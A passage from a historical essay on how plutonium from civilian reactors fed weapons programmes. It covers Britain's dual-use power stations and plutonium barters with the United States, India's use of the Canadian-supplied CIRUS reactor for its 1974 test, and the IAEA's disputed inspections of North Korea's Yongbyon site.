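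Another Labour MP, Arthur Palmer, set out the objections in a debate on 11 July (Hansard, 1958). He thought Britain damaged its standing by mixing the two purposes after boasting of its lead in peaceful power. He also doubted the need, since the Authority would soon have eight of its own reactors making military plutonium. Engineers had told him that running a station this way would cost an extra £12 million to £15 million a year. He argued that if operators took fuel out early for military reasons, Britain would never learn what its most modern stations could do commercially, and foreign buyers would distrust the figures.

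Sir Ian Horobin replied for the government that the capital cost was under 1 percent of a station's cost and that the state would bear it. The Authority would adjust the price it paid for used fuel so that the Board lost nothing. Two earlier stations, Berkeley and Bradwell, could not be modified and would show how the fuel performed over its full life. Operators could also leave some fuel in place at Hinkley Point. He added that running such a reactor always produced plutonium in any case.

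Horobin answered the engineering objection and the worry about electricity bills fairly well, but his last argument was weaker. A Magnox reactor makes plutonium whatever its owner wants, but the owner decides when to take the fuel out, and that was the decision in dispute. A price adjusted to hide the military cost would also have done little to reassure a foreign customer who wanted to know the true price.

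Maudling said in August 1958 that the government would decide later whether the three stations would ever make military plutonium (Hansard, 1958). The following May, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan promised that nuclear stations would run "first and foremost to generate electricity", but he refused to rule out design changes that favoured plutonium (Hansard, 1959). A month later Maudling cut the plan back to Hinkley Point alone, citing a new agreement with the United States and a new estimate of supplies (Hansard, 1959). Palmer had been at least partly right to doubt the need.

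The civilian label on these stations had practical value, although it was not a cover for the military option, which nobody hid. Parliament had accepted a large building programme because of coal, and three years later the government could add a military option for a small fraction of the cost. Maudling said that any other way of providing it would have been extremely expensive. Separate military reactors would also have needed their own public justification.

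The civilian label mattered more in France, which had not formally decided to build a bomb when it began its own gas-graphite reactors. A five-year plan of 1952 funded plutonium-producing reactors at Marcoule, and its supporters could justify them by pointing to future breeder reactors. The first Marcoule reactor started up in 1956. The prime minister, Félix Gaillard, did not order preparations for a nuclear test until 1958, and the test took place in 1960 with plutonium from Marcoule. Meanwhile, the state electricity company built larger reactors of the same family for power. In the mid-1950s some French officials wanted the bomb and others wanted energy, and the same reactors served both aims, much as in Sweden's joint programme, though only France went on to build weapons.

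### Plutonium in exchange for uranium and tritium

The American agreement that made the other modifications unnecessary was part of a larger trade. Under a 1958 defence pact, Britain sent the United States 5.37 tonnes of plutonium between 1960 and 1979. In return, Britain received 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 6.7 kg of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in weapons. The Ministry of Defence divides the trade into three barters.

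| Barter | Years | Plutonium sent | Where it came from | Use in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1960–1969 | 0.5 tonnes | Calder Hall and Chapelcross | Some military use before 1964 |
| B | 1964–1969 | 4.1 tonnes | Included plutonium from civil stations | US assurance that no civil plutonium went into weapons |
| C | 1975–1979 | 0.8 tonnes | Calder Hall and Chapelcross | Some in weapons |

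In April 1964, Prime Minister Sir Alec Douglas-Home assured the Commons that Britain was gradually ending military plutonium production and had no plans to use plutonium from civil reactors in its own weapons. He added that the Americans had no intention of using British plutonium in theirs (Hansard, 1964).

Even if both governments kept to the assurance, the civil stations still helped the British weapons programme. Britain wanted the uranium and tritium for defence, and it got them partly in exchange for plutonium from power stations. The assurance covered American use of the plutonium, which included reactor research, but did not limit what Britain did with the materials it received. The ministry does not say how much of the plutonium traded in Barter B came from civil stations, so no one can work out from its figures how much of the uranium Britain got in exchange for civil plutonium.

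Official accounts of the assurance also differ. The Ministry of Defence's *The United Kingdom's Defence Nuclear Weapons Programme*, a summary of the same historical review, applies the assurance to all British plutonium sent since 1964. The full account states that Barter C was exempt and that some of its plutonium went into American weapons. The full account is more credible because it agrees with a ministerial answer in Hansard (1985) that the United States could decide how to use plutonium from Britain's military reactors.

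Statewatch's *BNF plutonium used in US tests* reports that British Nuclear Fuels, the state company that took over the two stations in 1971, confirmed that the United States used their plutonium in bomb tests in 1962. The report calls this plutonium "civilian grade", whereas the ministry counts both stations as military producers. Each station served both civil and military purposes, so knowing which station a batch of fuel came from does not establish how the operators had treated it.

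### Separation on paper

Britain broke no safeguards rule by making weapons plutonium in its power stations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not limit how much plutonium the five nuclear-weapon states may make, and they choose which facilities to offer for inspection. From 1973 Euratom, the European nuclear authority, inspected British nuclear material unless the government intended it for defence. The government fuelled Calder Hall and Chapelcross with uranium it had kept outside safeguards.

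The civil and military programmes separated slowly. The Ministry of Defence took over the weapons site at Aldermaston in 1973. In 1995 the government announced that it had stopped making material for nuclear explosives, and it then opened Calder Hall to inspection. Chapelcross remained closed to inspectors because it still made tritium, though they later gained access to its spent fuel on arrival at Sellafield (formerly Windscale). After a defence review in 1998, the government placed 4.1 tonnes of non-weapons-grade plutonium at Sellafield under safeguards and promised to add 0.3 tonnes of surplus weapons-grade material.

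The review also led the ministry to reconstruct the history of its plutonium. Aldermaston had acquired 16.83 tonnes by March 1999, and the records showed that 13.61 tonnes had left. The remaining stock should have been 3.22 tonnes, but it was 3.51 tonnes. The ministry blames poor early records for the surplus of 0.29 tonnes, which is only 1.7 percent of the total acquired but about 36 of the IAEA's significant quantities. A shortfall of that size in a country under full safeguards would cause alarm. The ministry doubts that any state with a weapons programme will ever be able to account for all its material exactly.

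Nearly half of all the plutonium that Sellafield delivered to Aldermaston arrived in the six years from 1964, just after Douglas-Home had said that military production was ending. These deliveries do not by themselves show that he broke his promise, because plutonium for the Barter B exchange passed through Aldermaston in those years. Staff there also made fuel for civil research reactors, and sent 2.8 tonnes of plutonium to one research site alone.

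The accounts do not list each reactor's output or track its fuel through reprocessing. Civil and military fuel went through the same plant, where operators at first processed weapons-grade material in separate batches to keep it pure. The company credited plutonium to its customers according to how much fuel it had reprocessed for them that year. The ministry compares this to a bank, which keeps each customer's balance without tracing individual notes. Because the method establishes only who owns the plutonium, it cannot be used to prove that none from a civil station ended up in a weapon.

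The ministry found no sign of such diversion, noting that Aldermaston sent about 2.4 tonnes more to civil research sites than it received from them. This is weak evidence because the calculation leaves out Sellafield, which supplied plutonium for both civil and military use. In 2001 an MP asked where the 0.3 tonnes of surplus weapons-grade plutonium had originally come from, and a defence minister answered that it was impossible to identify the source (Hansard, 2001).

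## India: a research reactor given for peaceful use and the 1974 explosion

India's first nuclear explosion, beneath the Thar Desert on 18 May 1974, used plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied on condition that India use it peacefully. The source of this plutonium is not in doubt, whereas British officials could not say which reactors had made some of theirs. India said it had kept its promise because this was a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The dispute was therefore about what "peaceful" meant, which India had been arguing about privately with Canada and the United States for several years.

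### The reactor and the two promises

CIRUS followed the design of NRX, a Canadian research reactor, and Canada provided it as aid under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth development programme for Asia. Under the agreement of 28 April 1956, as described in an archive summary, *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada paid the external costs of designing and manufacturing the reactor and supervising its installation, and it trained Indian staff. India provided the site, at Trombay near Bombay, and local labour and materials. The reactor ran from 1960 until 2010, according to the National Security Archive.

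CIRUS generated no electricity. Scientists used it for experiments, training and making radioactive isotopes. It ran on natural uranium and heavy water, a combination that had high weapons potential but was normal for research reactors of the time. Canada was to supply the fuel, but Indian engineers soon made some of their own, which weakened Canada's control over the reactor.

The United States supplied the heavy water for CIRUS, which is why the reactor's name ends in "US". According to minutes in the ICAAD archive, the US Atomic Energy Commission approved 11 short tons for an NRX-type reactor in India, in addition to 10 tons it had already authorised. The commissioners formally found that the sale served the interest of national security. *Ploughshares and Swords* (Sarkar 2022), a history of the Indian programme, links early American shipments to another reactor, but the minutes clearly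 describe CIRUS.

India made separate promises of peaceful use to its suppliers, Canada and the United States, in clauses that did not mention explosions. Abraham and Ramana, two scholars of the Indian programme, quote the promise to Canada, which covered "the reactor and any products resulting from its use", including plutonium. The American contract of March 1960 limited the heavy water to "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes", according to a State Department telegram (1970).

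Canada relied mainly on the promise, since the IAEA had no inspection system in 1956. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's atomic programme, was determined to keep such a system weak. At the conference on the IAEA's statute in New York, he objected that controls would follow nuclear material from an aided project into every later use, creating an "infinite chain of control". He added that the controls would fall only on countries that needed the agency's help. Sarkar shows that the French delegate, Bertrand Goldschmidt, was Bhabha's ally, and that Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US commission, warned President Eisenhower that India's attitude might prevent a cooperation agreement. Bhabha's complaint about unequal treatment was fair, but inspectors would have needed the chain of control he opposed to follow plutonium from CIRUS into a reprocessing plant and out again.

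### The reprocessing plant at Trombay

India opened a reprocessing plant on the same site in 1964. The plant used American technology that Washington had declassified under Atoms for Peace, and an American firm, Vitro International, supplied blueprints. Because Indians built the plant themselves, no supplier could demand to inspect it. Sarkar considers the transfer of the blueprints legitimate and uncontroversial for its time, when reprocessing plants did not yet cause alarm.

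Bhabha had a civilian use for the plutonium, which he presented as part of a three-stage plan at a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1958. India has little uranium but a great deal of thorium, which cannot sustain a chain reaction until a reactor has converted some of it into uranium-233. In the first stage, natural-uranium reactors would generate electricity and make plutonium. In the second, breeder reactors would use that plutonium. In the third, another type of reactor would eventually run on thorium.

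The plan made sense for a country with India's resources, and India still follows it. The timing is harder to explain, because India's first small breeder did not start until 1985, about two decades after the Trombay plant opened. For years, there was little civilian demand for the plutonium beyond research. As with France's breeders, the delay does not prove bad faith, but Sarkar argues that the plan was deliberately designed to give CIRUS plutonium an official peaceful use while keeping it available for weapons.

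### Warnings before the test

In 1961 the US embassy in New Delhi suspected that Bhabha and the defence minister, V. K. Krishna Menon, wanted nuclear weapons. That September George McGhee, head of policy planning at the State Department, proposed helping India test a device before China did, so that the first Asian country to do so would be non-communist. Secretary of State Dean Rusk rejected the idea because it contradicted American policy against the spread of nuclear weapons. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war.

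By 1968 Canadian officials were "unsettled" by signs that India might be developing a nuclear device, according to the National Security Archive. Two years later the State Department asked its embassy whether Indian leaders understood the American view of peaceful explosions. The department argued that the technology was indistinguishable from weapons technology and that developing such explosives was "tantamount" to developing weapons. Washington would not regard making explosives with CIRUS plutonium as a peaceful use, whatever their intended purpose.

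The United States formally raised this with India in an aide-mémoire of 16 November 1970. India replied that it did not intend to develop nuclear weapons but had wide scope to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*, a report on declassified documents. Canadian Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau also warned India in 1971. Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi answered that the obligations were mutual, that neither government could change them alone, and that there was no need to interpret them for a hypothetical case.

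These exchanges make it hard to believe that any of the three governments misunderstood the others. In February 1972 the State Department's intelligence bureau predicted that India would defend a test by calling it peaceful and therefore consistent with its agreements. The National Security Archive published this assessment in *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011).

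The same papers show that it was much harder to predict whether India would test. American analysts knew that India could build a device, and in August 1972 they estimated that it could do so within a few days to a year of deciding to. They put the chance that it had already decided at "roughly even". In June 1972 a Japanese diplomat, Ryohei Murata, had told the Americans that India had decided to test in the Thar Desert, but they discounted this because it was not his ministry's official view. In 1973 John Pinajian, the US Atomic Energy Commission's representative in India, became suspicious, partly because the director of the Trombay research centre would not let him in to run an approved experiment. Five months before the test, the embassy thought an early test was less likely than in previous years.

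A later review by the US intelligence community blamed the failure to predict the test on low priorities and poor communication. According to the review, the August 1972 estimate should have put the odds at 60 to 40 in favour of a decision to test. Even that estimate would have been only modest help to a president deciding whether to threaten sanctions. Better intelligence might have detected preparations at the test site, but by then Canada had long since supplied the reactor and the United States the heavy water.

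### Did India break its promises?

India's legal case was stronger than its critics usually admit. In 1957, a year after the Canadian agreement, the United States began Project Plowshare, a programme to use nuclear explosions for work such as digging harbours and releasing natural gas. The United States carried out its last Plowshare explosion only a year before India's test, and the Soviet Union had a larger programme. The drafters of the NPT had thought they needed to ban "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as nuclear weapons. The treaty also offered members the benefits of peaceful explosions carried out for them by the nuclear-weapon states. India had not signed it, and its promises to Canada and the United States were less specific than the treaty's terms.

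The United States answered that a state without nuclear weapons gains the ability to make them from its first explosion, whatever it calls the device. Plowshare had not given the United States that ability, because it already had nuclear weapons. Abraham and Ramana agree that there is no inherent technical difference between setting off a peaceful device and a weapon. In effect, Washington wanted to judge India by what it did, not why, as the consultants of 1946 had recommended. But the promises of 1956 and 1960 referred to purposes, and a supplier cannot change a contract by announcing its own interpretation ten years later. The warnings matter more as evidence that India knew the risk it was taking with its suppliers.

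India's defence depended on the test having a peaceful purpose, a claim that later became hard to maintain. Raja Ramanna, who had directed the Trombay centre and helped to lead the project, said in 1997 that the device was a bomb. In a 2006 report described by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the American arms-control specialist Joseph Cirincione wrote that India now admitted to testing a weapon design and had cheated on its commitment to Canada. Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986) had already argued that India called the device peaceful because it had promised to use the reactor and heavy water only for peaceful purposes. If the purpose was military, India broke its promise even on its own reading. It probably did break it, although an ambiguous clause let India contest this for more than twenty years.

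### Weapons from the start, or an option taken up later?

Historians disagree about when the Indian programme acquired a military aim. Sarkar describes a large enterprise that served both civilian and military ends from its beginnings in the 1940s. Its leaders wanted freedom of action, so they bought or built many kinds of technology and left it unclear which parts served which purpose. Jawaharlal Nehru, soon to be India's first prime minister, said in January 1947 that atomic energy might serve war or peace and that India would develop it to the fullest. Bunn also finds that the civilian and military sides were substantially integrated from the start.

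Others place the important decisions much later. George Perkovich, whose history of the Indian bomb is a standard work, conjectures that support in principle for a nuclear explosive became firm by late 1971. Concentrated work on its components began in the spring of 1972, and Gandhi approved final preparations that September. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, suggests that she may have been responding to intelligence that Pakistan had decided to seek a bomb. The scholar Joshi cites a classified April 1970 assessment from the prime minister's office warning that Pakistan would see an Indian bomb as aimed solely at it.

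After China's test in 1964, Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri allowed Bhabha to study a peaceful underground explosion. Bhabha died in January 1966, and his successor, Vikram Sarabhai, stopped the work, though scientists at Trombay later resumed it. The government had probably not yet committed to a bomb, since it let a change of chairman interrupt the project.

The two accounts are therefore less opposed than they appear. Sarkar's evidence is strong on the choice of equipment and on Bhabha's resistance to inspection, both of which kept a military option open. The evidence is weaker that India had decided to use that option, a decision that seems to have come in the early 1970s. For Canada in 1956, the difference would have mattered little in practice. Even if Canada had known India's intentions exactly, it might have found no plan to build a bomb, and the reactor would still have been available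 to a later government that wanted one.

### What the suppliers did next

Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days of the test and ended it formally in 1976. It stopped sending fuel and equipment, and the Soviet Union replaced it as a supplier. The Soviets had tried to discourage India from testing but did not criticise the test afterwards because they valued good relations more. The cut-off hurt India's power programme, which had depended on Canadian heavy-water designs, and Indian engineers had to finish a second power reactor in Rajasthan without Canadian help. It had much less effect on India's ability to build weapons, because CIRUS and the Trombay plant were already working.

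The United States responded more cautiously. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156*, a memorandum from August 1974, one official saw a "compelling political need" to confront India over CIRUS, because other potential nuclear states were watching. But he wanted to wait until the two governments had finished discussing assurances for Tarapur, a power station the United States had supplied. The United States still had an interest in keeping India as a customer, even though India had ignored its warning.

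Seven supplier governments, including the Soviet Union, met in London in 1975 and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* calls the group a direct American response to the Indian test. The group's guidelines, published in 1978, required recipients to explicitly rule out any nuclear explosive device, which closed the gap in the Canadian and American clauses. They also called for IAEA safeguards on exported items and restraint in selling reprocessing plants.

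In the same year, Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which made safeguards on all of a country's peaceful nuclear activities a condition of major American nuclear exports to states without recognised nuclear-weapon status. Leventhal (2005), in *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement*, attributes the law to CIRUS and the discovery of a "secret" American role in supplying the heavy water. That role can hardly have been secret for long, since according to the commission's memorandum it was widely known in August 1974 and Canadian officials had taken pains to publicise it. American nuclear exports to India stopped a few years after the test.

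The test also strengthened the NPT, at least in the short term. O'Mahoney, who studied why Italy, Japan and South Korea ratified the treaty soon afterwards, finds that the explosion spurred the treaty's supporters in the United States and Canada to act. India stayed outside the treaty and tested openly declared nuclear weapons in 1998. By then, most of the world's suppliers refused to sell it reactors or fuel.

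### Dividing the programme in two

In July 2005 President George W. Bush promised to seek full civil nuclear cooperation with India. In exchange, Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to separate civilian from military facilities and put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards. The arrangement needed a change in American law, a new safeguards agreement and an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which granted it in September 2008. The US–India agreement took effect that year.

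India drew up the list after long negotiations with Washington and published its separation plan in 2006. Officials considered whether inspecting a facility would harm national security, as well as what it produced. They could also leave out a facility doing civilian work if it stood on a larger site of strategic importance. India put 14 of its 22 power reactors in operation or under construction on the civilian list, which meant that it agreed to open them to inspectors. Several of these were already under safeguards, or due to be, because foreign suppliers had required it. The other eight were heavy-water reactors that also served the electricity grid, and some were of the same design as reactors on the civilian list.

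CIRUS was hard for India to classify as either military or civilian. Calling it military would concede that a reactor promised for peaceful use belonged to the weapons programme, while calling it civilian might lead inspectors and suppliers to ask about the plutonium it had already made, which according to Dawn included much of India's weapons stockpile. Nobody had to settle the reactor's status because India promised to close it in 2010 and did so.

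American negotiators wanted the breeders on the civilian list, but India refused. The published plan said that breeder technology was still at the research stage and needed time to mature. Anil Kakodkar, who headed India's Atomic Energy Commission, had been franker in a newspaper interview that February, saying that both long-term energy security and the nuclear deterrent required keeping breeders off the list. Safeguards also posed a practical difficulty because they would have followed a breeder's plutonium into the plants that make and reprocess its fuel, much as Bhabha had complained in 1956. India promised to put future civilian breeders under safeguards but reserved the right to decide which ones were civilian.

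Critics argued that the deal would help the weapons programme even if India never misused an imported item. India was short of uranium, and foreign fuel for its civilian reactors would free its own uranium for reactors not listed as civilian. K. Subrahmanyam, an influential Indian strategist who supported the agreement, had made the same point in 2005 as an argument for listing as many power reactors as possible as civilian. Critics worried more about the breeder reactor then under construction, which the physicists Alexander Glaser and M. V. Ramana estimated in 2007 could make up to 140 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a year, more than 17 significant quantities. Others objected that the deal set a bad example, since India would receive the trade that NPT members had accepted full inspection to obtain, without joining the treaty.

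Defenders of the deal replied that India already had nuclear weapons and that refusing to sell it power stations would not make it give them up. They also argued that the deal would open more reactors to inspectors and let India burn less coal. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, welcomed it as a way to bring India closer to the non-proliferation system. These were reasonable arguments, but the additional inspections did little to limit the arsenal because India had chosen which facilities to exempt. The IAEA can check that imported fuel stays in peaceful use at civilian facilities, but it has no comparable way to check what India does with the domestic uranium that this fuel replaces. The arsenal has since grown, though more slowly than the critics' estimates of India's capacity would have allowed.

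### The breeder at Kalpakkam

That argument centres on the Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor at Kalpakkam in southern India, which is planned to produce 500 megawatts of electricity. It first reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, on 6 April 2026. Construction began in 2004, and India had hoped to start operation in 2010. Over that time the estimated cost rose from ₹3,492 crore to ₹8,181 crore (a crore is ten million), according to IPFM's *India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor reaches criticality* (2026).

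The Indian government presents the reactor as the start of Bhabha's second stage. The Press Information Bureau's official briefing, *A New Chapter in India's Nuclear Journey* (2026), explains that the reactor runs on MOX fuel containing plutonium from the spent fuel of heavy-water reactors. A blanket of uranium-238 around the core makes more plutonium, and engineers intend eventually to put thorium in the blanket. This is a recognisable energy plan, and any plutonium India took for weapons could not be used to start the next breeder. But the reactor remains outside IAEA safeguards, so outsiders cannot verify where its plutonium goes.

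A reactor that has reached criticality still has to go through tests at rising power before it can supply electricity. In August 2026 the minister Jitendra Singh told Parliament that the government had allocated ₹2,580 crore over five years for the breeder's construction and commissioning, of which its operator had spent ₹1,600 crore (Business Standard, *Govt allocated ₹81,287 crore to NPCIL in five years*, 2026). No connection to the grid had been reported by then. The large plant meant to reprocess the breeder's fuel was originally due in 2014 and is now expected in December 2029. The new plutonium will stay in the fuel and blanket until India reprocesses them, there or at one of its other plants.

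## North Korea: what inspectors found at Yongbyon

In North Korea, inspectors first had to find out how much plutonium there was, whereas India's suppliers knew where its plutonium had come from and argued with India about its purpose. The North Korean government had declared that it separated a small amount of plutonium once, for research. Inspections began in May 1992, and by July the IAEA had evidence that this declaration was wrong, though it has never been able to establish by how much.

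### A reactor, a "laboratory" and a late agreement

From the end of the 1950s, the Soviet Union helped North Korea build a nuclear research centre at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, a 1977 agreement opened two research facilities there to inspection. North Korean engineers later built their own 5-megawatt reactor, which used natural uranium fuel and a graphite moderator, much like the British reactors at Calder Hall. It started up in 1986. The government called it an experimental power reactor, and the usual civilian argument for the design applied, since the country had its own uranium and, at the time, no enrichment plant. Two larger graphite reactors, of 50 and 200 megawatts, were under construction.

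North Korea called a large building near the reactor the Radiochemical Laboratory and said it was for research on the fuel cycle. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, saw it in May 1992 and said the agency would call it a reprocessing plant once it was complete.

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, in return for a Soviet promise of power reactors. The treaty gives new members about 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but North Korea took until April 1992. The IAEA caused a little of the delay by sending the wrong form of agreement. For most of that time, North Korea refused to conclude the agreement because of the American nuclear weapons stationed in South Korea, which the United States withdrew in late 1991. In January 1992, the two Koreas promised each other not to have reprocessing or enrichment plants.

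### How samples contradicted the declaration

On 4 May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its initial report, a list of all its nuclear material. North Korea said it had reprocessed fuel from the 5-megawatt reactor only once, in 1990, at the Radiochemical Laboratory, and had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods. Damage is an ordinary reason to take fuel out early, and 90 grams is about 1 percent of a significant quantity.

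Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste left from separating it. Both reflect how long the fuel spent in the reactor, the plutonium through its mixture of isotopes and the waste through its fission products, which build up and decay in known ways. If operators had reprocessed one batch of fuel once, the plutonium and the waste should have matched each other and the fuel's declared history.

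The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) lists two mismatches. The plutonium did not match the declared history of the fuel, and the plutonium and the waste did not match each other or North Korea's claim of a single reprocessing campaign. Published accounts of the analysis also describe signs that plutonium was separated in 1989, 1990 and 1991. These dates come from americium, an element that some plutonium slowly turns into. Reprocessing removes americium, so the amount that has built up since then gives a rough date for the separation.

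The IAEA could therefore conclude that the declaration was wrong or incomplete, but it could learn little from such samples about the total amount of plutonium. In January 1993 its officials told North Korea that they could not rule out additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms". A few grams might have come from undeclared laboratory trials, while several kilograms would have approached the amount needed for a weapon. US intelligence agencies thought the larger figure more likely. They suspected that North Korea had replaced much of the reactor's fuel during a long shutdown in 1989, which could have given it enough plutonium for one or two bombs. They based this estimate on what the reactor could have produced, and nobody outside North Korea had seen the material.

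The IAEA could have narrowed the range by examining more of the waste, which would have indicated how much fuel had gone through the plant, or by measuring the fuel still in the reactor, but North Korea blocked both.

### The refused special inspection

IAEA officials briefly visited two suspected waste sites at Yongbyon in September 1992. One turned out to have nothing to do with nuclear work. At the other, they saw only part of a building under military control, and later information indicated that the building also had a lower floor. The IAEA asked to return and take samples, and to see another site nearby.

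North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the IAEA was relying on information from a third party, meaning American satellite photographs. The second objection deserved an answer, because the Korean War had ended in an armistice without a peace treaty, and an inspectorate that acts on one member's intelligence could end up serving that member. The IAEA answered that its own samples had first raised the doubts, and that it could not then ignore what it knew about the two sites. The timing supports this, since the discrepancies appeared in July, before officials had visited either site.

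On 9 February 1993, Blix formally requested access under the special inspection clause, which applies when a state's information is not enough for the IAEA to do its job. The agency had never before used the clause to pursue suspected undeclared material. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April, the IAEA's Board of Governors found North Korea in non-compliance for denying access. It also found that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. The Board lacked the evidence to find that North Korea had diverted plutonium.

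After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it was due to take effect. It then claimed a unique status under which inspectors could maintain their cameras and seals but could not investigate its past activities. A 1994 paper circulated at the United Nations, which sets out the North Korean side of the dispute, argues that Washington had in effect accepted this. It quotes Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, describing the inspections as a check on diversion "since the previous full inspection". The IAEA replied that its inspections could not depend on North Korea's talks with another government.

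The second source of evidence, the fuel in the reactor, was lost in the spring of 1994. North Korea had said that the reactor still held its first load of fuel. If so, the rods would show exposure going back to 1986. If operators had replaced many of them in 1989, the replacements would show less. The IAEA had explained more than a year earlier that it needed to select certain rods and set them aside as they came out. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994), North Korea reported on 12 May that it had begun unloading without these measures. It turned down three alternatives, although the agency saw no technical or safety reason against any of them, and by early June it was too late to select the rods. Inspectors could be reasonably confident that nobody had diverted the fuel they watched coming out, but they could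 no longer reconstruct what had happened in earlier years.

The Board suspended most technical aid, and North Korea withdrew from the IAEA. The Clinton administration sought sanctions and studied an air strike on Yongbyon. The crisis eased when former president Jimmy Carter met Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, in June and the two governments returned to talks.

### The Agreed Framework

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze and later dismantle its graphite reactors and the reprocessing plant. In return, it would receive two light-water reactors of about 1,000 megawatts each, with a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was finished. An international consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), would build the reactors. About 8,000 spent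 fuel rods would stay in storage at Yongbyon under IAEA monitoring.

The agreement postponed the dispute over the 1992 declaration. North Korea did not have to satisfy the IAEA about its past production until much of the first light-water reactor was complete, but it had to do so before the main nuclear components arrived. It was reasonable to put stopping future production first, though critics disliked the delay. The disputed past production might have been enough for one or two bombs, whereas Gallucci estimated that the two unfinished graphite reactors could have made enough plutonium for nearly 30 a year.

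North Korea had asked for light-water reactors in 1993. The offer also fit the government's stated aim of producing electricity, because the country would gain far more generating capacity than it gave up.

Analysts thought these reactors less suited to weapons because they would depend on foreign enriched fuel, have to shut down for refuelling and normally run their fuel to a high burnup. North Korea had also designed its reprocessing plant for a different kind of fuel.

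The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* calls the promised reactors "proliferation-resistant". The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* calls them "less useful", which is more accurate. The two reactors would have discharged roughly 40 tonnes of fuel a year, containing some 400 kg of plutonium, or about 50 significant quantities. Opponents of the deal emphasized this total, but the plutonium would have been in spent fuel under inspection, and a government that seized it would have lost its fuel supply and most of the electricity it had bargained for.

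### Why the deal ended

The freeze on plutonium held for eight years. In October 2002 American officials told North Korea that they knew of a secret programme to enrich uranium. They reported that North Korean officials had admitted to it, but North Korea denied making the admission. KEDO stopped the oil shipments in November. In December, North Korea disabled the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled its inspectors. That month the IAEA's *Report by the Director General* noted that the agency still could not verify the 1992 declaration. In January 2003 North Korea said it was leaving the NPT at one day's notice, arguing that it had already served the rest of the required three months' notice in 1993. It then reprocessed the stored fuel, and in October 2006 it tested a nuclear device.

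According to the Bush administration, North Korea cheated by obtaining enrichment technology through the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan while it was receiving oil in return for its restraint. The Agreed Framework dealt mainly with plutonium, but it also committed North Korea to implementing the 1992 declaration between the two Koreas, which banned enrichment plants.

North Korea and some American critics of the Bush administration put more of the blame on Washington. Republicans who disliked the deal won control of Congress within weeks of its signature. Oil often arrived late, and the United States was slow to ease sanctions or move towards normal relations. KEDO did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002, when the first reactor was supposed to be nearly finished. By then President Bush had called North Korea part of an "axis of evil". On this account,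 North Korea pursued enrichment in case the United States defaulted on the deal, and Washington gave up a working freeze because of a programme that was still years from producing much enriched uranium.

The first account is stronger on who broke the agreement, since North Korea probably did so first. Its dealings with Khan's network probably began in the 1990s, so Bush's hostility cannot explain them, though the earlier delays might. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall at Yongbyon that it said held 2,000 centrifuges, so the enrichment programme was real. The second account is stronger on what should have happened next. The American response made the outcome worse, because stopping the oil shipments did not limit enrichment and removed North Korea's main reason to keep its plutonium programme frozen.

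### Correct and complete

The IAEA had suffered a worse embarrassment in Iraq a year before inspectors reached Yongbyon. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors had regularly visited its main nuclear centre without finding anything seriously wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found a large undeclared effort to enrich uranium for weapons, some of it at that centre.

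Since then the IAEA has put much more weight on the difference between a correct declaration and a complete one. A declaration is correct if the listed material is present in the stated form and amount, which inspectors can test by counting, weighing and sampling. It is complete if the state has left nothing out. To test completeness, inspectors have to look for signs of undeclared material and work, and finding none never quite proves that there is none. The slides in *Perspectives on the DPRK* (2019), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, treat both conditions as necessary before the IAEA can say that all of a country's nuclear material is under safeguards.

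Inspectors did better in North Korea than in Iraq, where they had mostly kept to the declared material and missed undeclared activity nearby. Their careful checks of North Korea's declared plutonium pointed to more that it had not declared. They then knew where they wanted to look, but their only formal means of getting in was a special inspection, which amounted to an accusation and which the state could refuse.

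The IAEA's Board approved the model Additional Protocol in May 1997 to deal with both problems. A state that accepts it reports on its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste. It also reports related research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of certain specialised equipment, and the purpose of each building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places, normally at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice for buildings on a site where they are already working. They may take environmental samples, because traces of nuclear work can reveal activity missing from the accounts. The state may shield commercial or military secrets, provided the inspectors can still answer their question.

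With a protocol in force in 1993, the IAEA could probably have asked routinely to see the disputed sites. North Korea could still have said no, but it would have been refusing something that other members accepted every week. About 140 states now have a protocol in force, and some suppliers make it a condition of nuclear exports. For states with only the older agreement, the IAEA limits its yearly conclusion to declared material. North Korea has never brought a protocol into force, and the European Union was still urging it to do so in September 2026 (EEAS, *EU Statement on Agenda item 6*, 2026).

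### Yongbyon in 2026

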